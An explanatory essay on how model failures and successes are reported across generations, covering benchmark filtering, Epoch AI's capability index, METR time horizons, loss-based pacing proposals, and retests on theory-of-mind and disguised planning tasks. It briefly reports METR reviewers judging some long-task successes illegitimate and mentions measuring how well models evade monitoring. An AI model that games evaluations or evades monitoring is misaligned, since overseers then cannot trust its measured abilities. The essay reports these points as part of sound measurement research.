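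Filtering in the other direction raises scores. *FUSE* (2026) used 649 questions from the same exam and left out any that none of its sampled answers got right. A randomly chosen answer was correct 52.1 per cent of the time. Comparing that figure with scores on the full exam would make models look better than they are.

Choosing questions that models fail can also select questions with wrong answer keys. If 20 of the 1,000 questions in the earlier example had wrong keys, and the researcher marked A wrong on all of them, faulty questions would make up 2 per cent of the original test but 20 per cent of the new one. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports that 16 of 99 physics questions from *Humanity's Last Exam* had reference answers that were incorrect or physically impossible. The filtering may not explain all of these errors, but a model that solved one of these questions correctly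 would have appeared to fail it.

Bowman still considers these methods useful for finding weaknesses and collecting training data. For benchmarks, Bowman recommends deciding what to measure, hiring careful people to write a representative set of questions, and checking the answers thoroughly. This is slower, but a small set of questions is enough.

### A rule for reporting failures

Bowman proposes that anyone who describes a model's failure on a test should make three things clear:

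1. what kind of model failed;
2. whether it is much less capable than the best current models for that kind of task;
3. whether someone designed the test to trick that model or a similar one.

Someone following the rule could still cite Jia and Liang, reporting that systems trained only on SQuAD lost about half their score in 2017 when researchers added sentences designed to mislead them, and that later models have lost much less. Ullman stated which model he tested and why, but GPT-4 soon changed how GPT-3.5 compared with the best models. Anyone citing a failure therefore has to check again how the tested model compares with the best ones.

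The rule leaves out how badly the model failed. Van Dijk and colleagues, who adopted Bowman's term in 2023, note that knowing a model had 51 per cent confidence in a wrong answer is more informative than knowing only that the answer was wrong. They also suggest testing a model on the same item several times and in several wordings.

Bowman deliberately made the rule apply only to failures. Developers try to preserve a model's successes in the next generation and fix its failures, so an old success is more likely than an old failure to hold for a new model. Developers also usually rerun well-known benchmarks on a new model, while a failure described in a single paper may never be retested.

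This reasoning holds on average, but successes can also disappear. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models*, tested six OpenAI models on 21 data sets and found that performance did not rise steadily from one model to the next. One test used restaurant reviews altered so that opinions about other features clashed with the opinion the model had to identify. On these, text-davinci-002 scored 66 per cent and its successor, text-davinci-003, scored 48 per cent, though their scores on the unaltered reviews were within a point of each other. Someone who cites an old success should therefore also name the model and say whether anyone has repeated the test.

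### What a sceptic can accept

A sceptic can accept nearly all of this. Bowman writes that when impressive benchmark scores usually lead to disappointment, it is rational to treat new ones with extreme scepticism, which is close to Ullman's position. But Ullman asked how much to believe a new success, while Bowman asked how far an old failure applies to a new model. Someone can doubt that GPT-4 has theory of mind without treating GPT-3.5's mistakes as proof that it doesn't.

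Sceptics can accept a high score on the Winograd test and still question what it measures. Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus, both prominent critics of claims about machine understanding, co-wrote *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022), which accepts that several systems had passed 90 per cent by 2019. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) argues that systems could exploit weaknesses in the test without having the intelligence it was meant to detect. Even *DeBERTa* (2020), which reported that its model had beaten the human average on SuperGLUE, adds that the model was "by no means" at a human level of language understanding.

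Bowman also considers a more philosophical argument, made by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller in 2020, that a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning. He finds this convincing if "meaning" is the relation between language and the world outside it. On that definition, a translation program could have a detailed internal picture of the world and still lack meaning, because it built the picture from text. The argument therefore does not predict which sentences the program will mistranslate. Bowman objects to papers that cite it as a finding about how well language models perform. One such paper used it to justify a new training technique that also relied on text alone, and so could not have solved the problem.

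Bowman's paper describes hype as real, harmful and probably worst in company publicity and the media. It criticises researchers too, including a team that claimed in 2018 to have matched human translators. But Bowman thinks that playing down what models can do is a bad way to fight hype. A company may see that a biased model saves time in screening job applicants. If researchers say that the model does not work, the company has little reason to believe their warning about bias. Underclaiming also leaves governments and researchers less prepared for the effects of models that work well.

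Some authors stress old failures to counter hype. Others may repeat an outdated result because a new method looks more valuable if the existing ones look bad. Bowman's rule helps in either case, because it requires facts about the test, not about the author's motives.

### Progress that nobody has measured

Taken too far, Bowman's argument would let people dismiss any failure by pointing to a newer model. Bowman wrote that there was "no reason to expect" current systems to fail as the 2017 ones had. That is weaker than saying they would succeed, but it is still slightly too strong, because old failures, like old successes, are some evidence about a similar successor. The failures Jia and Liang reported were only weak evidence about the newer systems because pretraining had changed so much.

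A model can also do well on one test of a weakness and still have the weakness. *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2024) describes a harder test related to Jia and Liang's, with whole paragraphs of misleading but believable text and questions that require several facts. GPT-4 was less affected than the other models in the study, but its score still fell from 87 to 80 with two fake paragraphs and from 91 to 77 with four. The 2017 scores were out of date by then, but newer models still had trouble with distracting text.

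Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, criticise what they call the "As Good As it Gets Assumption", the idea that language-model research as it stands in 2026 is the limit of what it can teach linguists. Gringras and Salahshoor, who measured how far published tests trail the best available models, caution that "distance from the frontier is not distance from truth". They do not know how many of the failures in those papers a newer model would repeat. When researchers retested 50 published behaviours, newer models still showed more than half of them.

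If nobody has repeated a test on newer models, the accurate claim is that the older model failed and the newer ones are untested. Bowman wanted to make such gaps rarer with software that lets researchers rerun an old analysis on a new model, and with public leaderboards that do this largely automatically.

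## The case for measuring the whole series of models

When researchers rerun the same test on every new model, as Bowman wanted, they get a series of results. Some of them regard the series as the real finding and each model as a single data point. The trend across the series shows how fast models are improving at a kind of task and roughly where the next one should land. A new model can make a finding about its predecessor look dated, but the trend lasts, because the new result is one more data point that either fits it or changes it.

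A single benchmark cannot track progress across a long series of models. The newsletter Understanding AI gives the example of MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on which guessing scores 25 per cent. GPT-2 scored 32.4 per cent, GPT-3 43.9, GPT-4 86.4, GPT-4o 88.7 and GPT-4.1 90.2. About 6.5 per cent of the questions contain errors, so no model can get much above 93 per cent without cheating. Scores rose little after GPT-4 because they were already near this limit, and MMLU alone would wrongly suggest that progress had almost stopped. To follow models for longer, researchers have combined many benchmarks into one scale, or measured tasks by how long they take people.

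### Joining many benchmarks

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate how able each model is and how difficult each benchmark is at the same time. Epoch AI, the research organisation where three of them work, uses the method for its Epoch Capabilities Index. The central formula is

$$\text{score}(m,b)=\sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m-D_b)\big)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}}$$

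Here *C* is the ability of model *m*, *D* is the difficulty of benchmark *b*, and α is the benchmark's slope. The logistic function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent.

Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1. For a model with an ability of 142, the number in the brackets is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, and the predicted score is 55 per cent. For a model with an ability of 150, it is 0.1 × 10 = 1, and the predicted score is 73 per cent. The formula can also be used to estimate ability from a score, so a score of 73 per cent on this benchmark suggests an ability of about 150.

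A benchmark's slope determines how quickly scores rise as models improve. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares ARC-AGI and WeirdML, which both have a difficulty of 145.4. To go from 20 to 80 per cent, a model needs about 13 more points of ability on ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21, and about 35 more on WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08.

The method can compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models link them. Suppose an old model took only an easy benchmark and a new model took only a hard one. If several models took both, their scores show how much harder the second benchmark is, which puts the old and new models on one scale. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, leaving out any model with results on three benchmarks or fewer. A program adjusted all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together until the predicted scores were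 as close as possible to the real ones. It used no data on release dates or computing power, so the rise in ability over time comes from the scores and not from an assumption that newer models are better.

The numbers on the scale have no meaning by themselves. Adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged, and so would doubling them all and halving the slopes. The scale therefore needs two fixed points, like the freezing and boiling points of water on the Celsius scale. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Ho and colleagues used different units, in which the first GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 is at 2.65.

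A benchmark is informative only about models whose ability is close to its difficulty. In the example above, going from 140 to 150 raises the predicted score by 23 percentage points, but going from 180 to 190 raises it by only one. *A benchmark is a sensor* describes the resulting trade-off for test designers. Questions of similar difficulty measure a narrow range of ability well, while the same number spread over many difficulties cover a wide range with more noise.

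Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates how hard the newest benchmarks are, because few models have done well on them yet. Epoch AI has since changed how it fits the formula. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) presents the change as a way to get better-justified estimates of uncertainty. Each model other than the two fixed ones now has a range that should contain its true ability with 90 per cent probability. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10 and 90 per cent, where the curve is steep enough to be useful.

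### Measuring tasks in human working time

METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced its measure, the 50 per cent time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, at which a model is expected to succeed half the time. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours, not to how long the model can work alone. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

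METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR arrives at the figure. It pays professionals with an average of about five years of relevant experience to attempt the tasks, which come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For each task, METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which is less sensitive to a single very slow attempt than an ordinary average. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates. The model gets tools and six attempts at each task, and human reviewers check the attempts that look like cheating.

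The last step is to fit a logistic curve to the results. In symbols,

$$P(\text{success})=\sigma\big(\beta\,(\log_2 h-\log_2 t)\big)$$

where *t* is the time the task takes a person, *h* is the model's horizon and β is the steepness of the curve. This is Epoch AI's formula with the logarithm of human time in place of difficulty. Suppose a model has a horizon of two hours and β is 0.7. Its chance of success is 67 per cent on a one-hour task and 33 per cent on a four-hour task. It reaches 80 per cent only on tasks of about half an hour, so the choice of success rate makes a large difference to the headline figure.

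The 50 per cent success rate that defines a model's time horizon is an average over tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its horizon is therefore a poor guide to whether it can do a particular two-hour task.

Horizons have grown roughly exponentially. METR (2026) estimated in January that they had doubled every 196.5 days over the whole series, which starts with models from 2019, and every 130.8 days since 2023. Its earlier estimate for the period since 2023, based on a smaller set of tasks, was 165.3 days. The margins of error overlap, but the estimated trend evidently depends on the tasks as well as the models.

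### Where the task set runs out

Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about five hours. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 two and a half months later, and METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12-hour estimate literally, because the task set has few very long tasks and METR had to guess how long people would need for many of them.

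A simplified calculation shows why the interval is so wide. Suppose the longest tasks in a set take people 16 hours and there are only ten of them. With β still at 0.7, a model that solves four of the ten has a horizon of about 11 hours, and one that solves eight has a horizon of about 63. With so few tasks, luck could easily account for the difference. If the model solves all ten, they put no upper limit on its horizon. (A real fit also uses the shorter tasks, but these help little once the model solves nearly all of them.)

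The comparison between the two models is probably more reliable than either model's figure. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 attempted the same kinds of task, so if METR misjudged how long a task takes people, the mistake affects both. We can therefore reasonably say that Opus 4.6 was better on these tasks, but not that it was 2.4 times better.

Figures for higher success rates are also more precise, because METR has many more tasks of an hour or two than longer ones. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* cites a METR report from May 2026 that estimated the best public models could do tasks of about 12 hours with 50 per cent success, with an interval from 5 to 61 hours. For 80 per cent success, the estimate was about an hour and a half, with an interval from 50 minutes to 2 hours 40 minutes. The upper bound is about 12 times the lower bound in the first interval but only about three times in the second. The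 same report found another weakness in the longest tasks, which was that reviewers judged at least 16 per cent of the attempts counted as successes on tasks of more than eight hours to be illegitimate.

In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The chart omitted some notable models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, because METR cannot test every release. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes the capabilities that matter for AI research as "getting harder to measure". The series is therefore least precise for the newest models, the ones people most want to know about.

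### Forecasting the next model

If the trend is the lasting result, it should help predict the ability of future models. Ho and colleagues found that the ability of the best models had risen by about 0.55 units a year on their scale (95 per cent interval 0.45 to 0.67), which is about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. They then checked what someone would have predicted in September 2024 by extending the trend observed up to then. The forecast was slightly too low.

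The date was chosen to make the forecast difficult. The first reasoning models appeared just afterwards, and every model that advanced the frontier in the following year was a reasoning model. The small error is encouraging because even this major change in training did not make the forecast useless. But the check covers only one year and one break in the trend.

On 14 January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a likely range of 15 to 40. By early March, Opus 4.6 was already at about 12 hours, and Cotra wrote that the forecast felt much too conservative. Such forecasts depend heavily on which period's trend is extended. Starting from five hours and running for 400 days, METR's long-run doubling time gives a horizon of about 20 hours, and its doubling time since 2023 gives about 42. Both doubling times come from the same data, and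 the current tasks could not reliably distinguish between horizons that long.

Forecasters therefore want to know early when a trend changes. Ho and colleagues used a program to fit two connected straight lines to their data and find where they meet. The lines met at April 2024, with growth of 0.35 units a year before and 0.69 after. On simulated data with no acceleration, the same procedure wrongly detected one 38 per cent of the time on average. Ho and colleagues recommend using it to spot possible accelerations that deserve a closer look.

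Even when the change is real, its cause may be unclear. METR has since studied progress at Anthropic, and *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives its main estimate that capabilities there are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks most of this speed-up probably comes from AI systems doing AI research.

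In a comment on the discussion thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offers another explanation. OpenAI's progress sped up in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's sped up by a similar amount only in late 2025. Each company may have had the same one-time speedup from training models to reason. The trend so far fits both explanations, but progress may well keep accelerating if METR's is right, while it could settle at the new speed if nostalgebraist's is.

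### A measure that does not saturate

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki argues for tracking the series of models by pretraining loss instead of benchmarks. Developers measure this loss after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of text. It measures how badly the model predicts text held back from training, so lower is better. The benchmarks of GPT-2's day were largely useless by the time of GPT-4, but loss can keep falling. On OpenAI's test text, it was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and it is below 0.8 for the newest models. Pachocki proposes that companies agree on limits based partly on loss, and pass each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough.

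On 4 December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied with the company's own loss figures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he agrees that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models practise tasks such as writing code and solving science problems and receive rewards for doing well. *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports Kaplan's comparison of OpenAI's loss figures with scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI.

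| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Anthropic's version of the ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models in the table have almost the same loss, and GPT-4.5 has the lowest of the four. On the index, o3 scores far above GPT-4o and well above GPT-4.5. A limit based on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 sooner than o3. The index scores in the table are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's because Anthropic adds many private benchmarks, according to the reference page *Epoch AI*.

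OpenAI's own chart has a similar gap. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* points out that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which are almost three years apart. It adds that companies divide text into pieces differently, which makes their losses hard to compare. Microsoft could put its MAI-2 model on OpenAI's scale only because it used the same test text and divided it the same way.

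凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) summarises two further objections from Kaplan. A company could easily avoid a limit by changing its training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable. A limit on pretraining alone could also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of unintended behaviour.

Kaplan wants companies to track loss alongside the abilities of finished models (using an index such as the ECI), how well models can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Kaplan also proposes that outside auditors work inside the companies, and that companies wait before using a new model to build the next one. Tracking several measures is safer than tracking loss alone, because a measure that never saturates can still miss most of what changed between two models. But this approach also brings back benchmarks,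 which have to be replaced repeatedly.

### What one number leaves out

The ECI formula predicts the same ranking of models on every benchmark, because a model's predicted score always rises with its ability. However, Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. On GeoBench, which involves images, several Claude models did worse than predicted, while Google's Gemini models tended to do better. Epoch AI acknowledges in its *FAQ* that a highly specialised model may get a low score despite being very capable in its own field.

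One number still predicts a good deal. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the predictions accounted for about 81 per cent of the variation between models on average, and on those with more than 25 scores, about 71 per cent. That is accurate enough to estimate roughly how far the model in a medical study was behind the best one available, but not to tell whether a particular model can read a map. The errors are useful too, because a model that scores far below its prediction on one benchmark probably has a specific weakness there.

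Equal distances on the scale need not be equal gains in any everyday sense. These distances depend on the assumption that every benchmark follows the same kind of S-shaped curve, and with a different curve "twice as fast" might become "one and a half times as fast". METR's hours are easier to understand, but nobody knows whether going from one hour to two is as large a step as going from ten to twenty. The two measures agree, which is some reassurance. When Ho and colleagues compared their ability scores with the logarithm of METR's horizons, a straight line accounted for 85 per cent of the variation.

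Both measures are also affected by the faults of their tests. Ho and colleagues list unrealistic tasks, errors in answer keys, and a probable bias towards mathematics and reasoning. Their method also gives each benchmark a weight that has little to do with its importance. Splitting a benchmark into two similar halves and entering both would roughly double its weight without adding any questions.

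Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real office tasks from Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, not even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two models at the top of its index, the ECI.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show models handling much shorter tasks in real research than extrapolations from METR's chart suggest, and that the gap is growing. METR partly agrees. Its tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and its two-hour tasks are closer to what a new employee could do in two hours than to what someone who knows the project could do. Models did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the models' work as a whole instead of running an automatic check.

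Ho and colleagues reply that researchers can apply the method to benchmarks they trust more, or give those benchmarks more weight. A more general defence is that if a benchmark overstates every model equally, it still gives the right trend, just as a ruler that reads 10 per cent too high still gives the right growth rate. This defence fails if the error grows from one model to the next. If performance on real tasks falls further behind performance on test tasks, or developers prepare each new model more thoroughly for the tests, the trend line will rise faster than the abilities people care about.

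Someone with Ullman's concerns would also object that a trend in average scores does not show whether a particular behaviour is robust. A model can improve from 142 to 150 on the ECI and still answer that Sam expects chocolate in a transparent bag of popcorn. It can even get worse on altered questions while its ordinary score barely changes, as text-davinci-003 did on Ye and colleagues' altered restaurant reviews.

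Researchers could also include altered tests in this method, for example by entering a set of altered false-belief stories as one more benchmark, with its own difficulty and slope. Suppose a model's general ability predicts a score of 73 per cent on those stories, but the model scores only 40. The shortfall would point to a weakness that the index alone does not show. To see whether it shrinks in later models, researchers would have to give each of them the same stories.

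## Do newer models pass the altered tests that older ones failed?

Ullman's eight altered stories have been online since February 2023, so a newer model might pass them because they were in its training data. To reduce this risk, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn wrote a new story for each of the eight changes (*Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, 2026). They gave the stories to four reasoning models (GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok 3 mini) and also tested Claude with its reasoning turned off.

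### New stories for Ullman's changes

Most of the new stories follow one of two plots. In the first, a shoe box labelled "nike shoes" holds children's toys, and Jake reads the label. In the second, Adu leaves a flower somewhere, and Lin moves it while Adu is at school. Models answered two questions about each story. They earned 1 point if the answer and the reasoning were both right, half a point if the reasoning came close or the model corrected itself in a follow-up, and nothing if the reasoning was wrong.

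| Change to the story | GPT-5 | Claude | DeepSeek R1 | Grok 3 mini | Claude, reasoning off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The box is see-through | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Jake cannot read the sign | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 0.5 | 1, 1 | 1, 0.5 |
| A friend has told Jake what the box holds | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0.5, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Jake filled the box and wrote the label | 1, 0.5 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
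| The flower's containers are transparent | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| The flower is on the furniture, not in it | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Lin phones Adu about the move | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0.5, 1 |
| Total out of 14 | 9.5 | 10 | 9 | 9 | 7 |

GPT-3.5 favoured the wrong answer in 15 of Ullman's 16 cases. On five of the seven changes in the table, the four reasoning models earned full marks for 34 of their 40 answers. The results are not strictly comparable, because the stories and scoring differ and GPT-3.5 never took the new test, but these differences are unlikely to explain such a large improvement.

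Outside the two hardest stories, GPT-5 scored zero only once, on a weak question. In that story, Jake, who cannot read, is driving to Leiden and passes a sign that points left for Leiden and right for Amsterdam. The question was which way Jake would turn, although the story gives him no reason to choose either direction.

No model earned full marks when the containers were transparent or the flower was in plain view on the furniture. In the second of these stories, Adu leaves the flower on a chest and Lin moves it to the top of a suitcase, where Adu should see it after coming home. Claude called this a "classic false belief task" and answered that Adu would look on the chest. De Haan and colleagues suggest both stories are hard because the reader has to picture the scene.

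The stories may also explain some of the failures. In each one, the reader is told that Adu does not know what happened while he was away, and is then asked where he will look. A person could reasonably answer that Adu would go to the chest first and notice the suitcase a moment later. De Haan and colleagues did not test people on the new stories, so nobody knows how many would give the expected answer. They also wrote a story for Ullman's eighth change, a question about the person who moved the object, but published no scores for it. The original version of that change was the cleanest test of the eight.

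De Haan and colleagues conclude that reasoning models have become more robust without gaining a new kind of reasoning about minds. With its reasoning off, Claude answered that Jake would believe the label, even though he had written it himself. When the researchers asked why, it reversed its answer and explained the mistake correctly. They take this as a sign that the model had the ability but did not use it reliably. They also cite a 2025 study by Yue and colleagues, which found that the training used for reasoning models mainly helps a model find answers it could already reach on some attempts.

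Their explanation is plausible, but the experiment cannot confirm it. Claude began its correction with "You're right to question this!", so it may have treated the follow-up as a hint that it was wrong. De Haan and colleagues also acknowledge that Claude with reasoning turned off is not the same as Claude before it was trained to reason.

### Stories in which the character is right

The paper also reproduces scores that Kim and colleagues published in 2025 for ParaphrasedToMi, a benchmark of reworded false-belief and true-belief stories like the one about John's cat.

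| Model | False-belief stories | True-belief stories | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.5% | 80.5% | 59.5% |
| o1-preview | 100% | 36% | 68% |
| o1, high effort | 97% | 49% | 73% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 62.5% | 65.5% | 64% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5% | 28.5% | 64% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 77% | 59.5% | 68.3% |

The average score of o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, was 8.5 points higher than that of GPT-4o, an earlier model. But o1-preview did far worse when the character was right. The setting that controls how much o3-mini reasons made no difference to its average, yet more reasoning made it much better on one type of story and much worse on the other. (More reasoning slightly improved o1's true-belief score, so the pattern is not universal.)

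These models seem to have learned to answer as if the character is mistaken, a habit Ullman also found in GPT-3.5. This habit would also explain why newer models still fail the story about the flower on the suitcase. Classic false-belief tests cannot detect it, because a model that always answers this way gets every question right.

This limits what we can learn from a much larger test of GPT-5. Nutchanon Yongsatianchot's study in the workshop volume *ToM4AI 2026* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026) ran 1,350 trials, 810 of them on GPT-5. In the test story, Alice puts a violin in a blue container and goes outside. Her sister moves the violin to another container and then rearranges all four containers. The model has to estimate the probability that Alice will look first in each container.

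GPT-5 gave the blue container a probability of almost 100 per cent every time, at all three reasoning settings. GPT-4o gave it about 77 per cent when the story said where the violin was, and 43 per cent when the story said only that the sister had moved the violin. GPT-4o mini gave it between 12 and 35 per cent. GPT-5 is clearly more reliable on this story, but all 1,350 trials use versions of it, and Alice is mistaken in every one.

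Adults who took a similar test in 2007 gave the blue container a probability of only 59 to 71 per cent, partly because they knew where the object really was. Yongsatianchot therefore warns that a model with perfect scores may still predict people's behaviour badly, because people reason less well than it predicts.

### Creating beliefs instead of describing them

Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, reversed the usual test. They told a model what each character should end up believing, and the model had to create those beliefs by moving people and objects between rooms. To make Liam wrongly believe that a clock is in the cupboard, for example, a model could let him see it there, send him out and then move it. The 600 tasks placed 120 sets of goals in each of five settings, including a hospital and a wedding reception.

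Slater and colleagues also turned each task into a set of ordinary questions about a finished story. The table covers the 440 tasks that could include false beliefs. A model passed only if it achieved every goal in the original version or answered every question correctly in the question version.

| Model | Passed by answering questions | Passed by acting |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 77% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 48% |
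| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 34% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 10% | under 1% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7% | 0% |

GPT-5 scored slightly lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro on the questions, but succeeded more than twice as often when the models had to act. It also completed 74 tasks for which it had answered at least one of the matching questions wrong. A weak score on a question test can therefore understate what a model can do.

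GPT-5 was the only model to beat the human participants on average, 40 people who had first passed two simple tasks. But its success rate varied more between settings, with a standard deviation of about five percentage points, compared with about one for people. This made it less robust than they were, since a change from a hospital to a hotel should not matter to someone who can track beliefs. The comparison is only approximate, because the participants dragged pictures around a screen while the models worked in text.

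A recent study may not test recent or powerful models. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, gave 192 short passages to 41 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In half of the passages, a character saw an object move. Only 14 models responded reliably to what the character knew. The best model was right 74.5 per cent of the time, about the same as a version of GPT-3 in an earlier study, while people were right 82.7 per cent of the time. The average model scored 56.4 per cent, not far above guessing.

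Trott and colleagues left out the most capable commercial models because companies disclose too little about how they train them. Most of the models in the main sample were small, and accuracy rose by about eight percentage points for every tenfold increase in the number of parameters. Many models that people still use therefore fail in the same ways as models from GPT-3's time, even if GPT-5 no longer shows most of those failures.

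### Planning with disguised names

A similar dispute concerns whether language models can plan. In *PlanBench*, Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues (2022) argued that most claims of success relied on everyday tasks, for which a model might remember a suitable plan. Their benchmark includes Blocksworld, a puzzle about rearranging stacks of blocks. A player can pick up, put down, stack or unstack blocks, but can hold only one at a time and cannot move a block that has another on top. A program checks each plan step by step and accepts any that works. In one example, GPT-4's plan passed even though it used six actions where four would have been enough.

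PlanBench also includes versions that disguise the actions and conditions by renaming them. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) lists 20 such disguises. In one, the four actions become "attack", "succumb", "overcome" and "feast", and in another, "tltezi", "jchntg", "deesdu" and "xavirm". The rules stay the same, so every solution to the ordinary puzzle also solves the disguised one once the names are swapped. The change doesn't affect a conventional planning program, but people would probably find the disguised puzzle harder to follow.

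The PlanBench team has retested new models on the same 600 small problems since 2022. In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024), the best ordinary language model, Llama 3.1 405B, solved 62.6 per cent of the problems when they used plain names. No ordinary model solved even 5 per cent when the names were disguised. Telling GPT-4 what the disguised names meant raised its score to only 10 per cent.

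OpenAI then released o1-preview. Within a week, the team found that it solved 97.8 per cent of the plain problems and 52.8 per cent of the disguised ones. They immediately made the test harder. O1-preview solved 37.3 per cent of the problems with random strings for names, and 23.6 per cent of 110 longer problems with plain names. When they gave it 100 problems with no solution, it recognised 27 as unsolvable and wrote a full but impossible plan for 54. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), published the following month, describes reasoning models as significantly better than their predecessors but still fallible.

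*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025, since updated with newer models) used much harder tasks. Its Blocksworld problems have up to 477 blocks, compared with at most five in PlanBench. The researchers created 45 new tasks for each of eight kinds of puzzle, 360 in all, and gave each model one attempt at each, without tools. The disguised versions replaced every name with a random string.

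| Model | Solved with plain names | Solved with disguised names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 157 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, the best conventional planner | 234 | 234 |

When the names were disguised, GPT-4.1 failed every task. The same change reduced GPT-5's successes by about a quarter and Gemini 3.1 Pro's by less than 6 per cent, so the weakness is much smaller in the newer models but has not disappeared. Gemini 3.1 Pro also had to reason at much greater length on the disguised tasks.

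In its written reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Pro often recognised four of the eight puzzles despite the random names, so it may have drawn on what it had learned about them in training. But it never recognised the other four, and it lost seven tasks in each group, falling from 104 to 97 on the puzzles it often recognised and from 141 to 134 on the others.

Planning programs still did much better on some puzzles. The best one solved all 45 elevator tasks, compared with 36 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and another solved 34 of the 45 planetary rover tasks, compared with 16 for Gemini. Planning programs also usually take seconds on a single processor core. The test accepted any valid plan, so it gives little evidence of whether language models can find the shortest one. Even so, the claim that language models cannot plan was a reasonable summary of the tests in 2022 and is no longer true.

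Later papers have nevertheless repeated the old conclusion. *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) states in the present tense that standard models fail reliably beyond a few blocks, citing papers from 2023 and 2024. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (October 2026), Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi write that language models "remain unreliable" at planning. They tested disguised names on one model, Qwen 2.5-72B, released in 2024. Its success rate on 40 Blocksworld problems fell from 67.5 to 40 per cent as they replaced more of the names.

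That experiment helps show why names matter, because the problems themselves stayed the same, but it is poor evidence about language models in October 2026. Even so, 40 per cent is far above what PlanBench had reported for ordinary models on disguised problems. The two tests used different problems and prompts, which may explain some of the difference.

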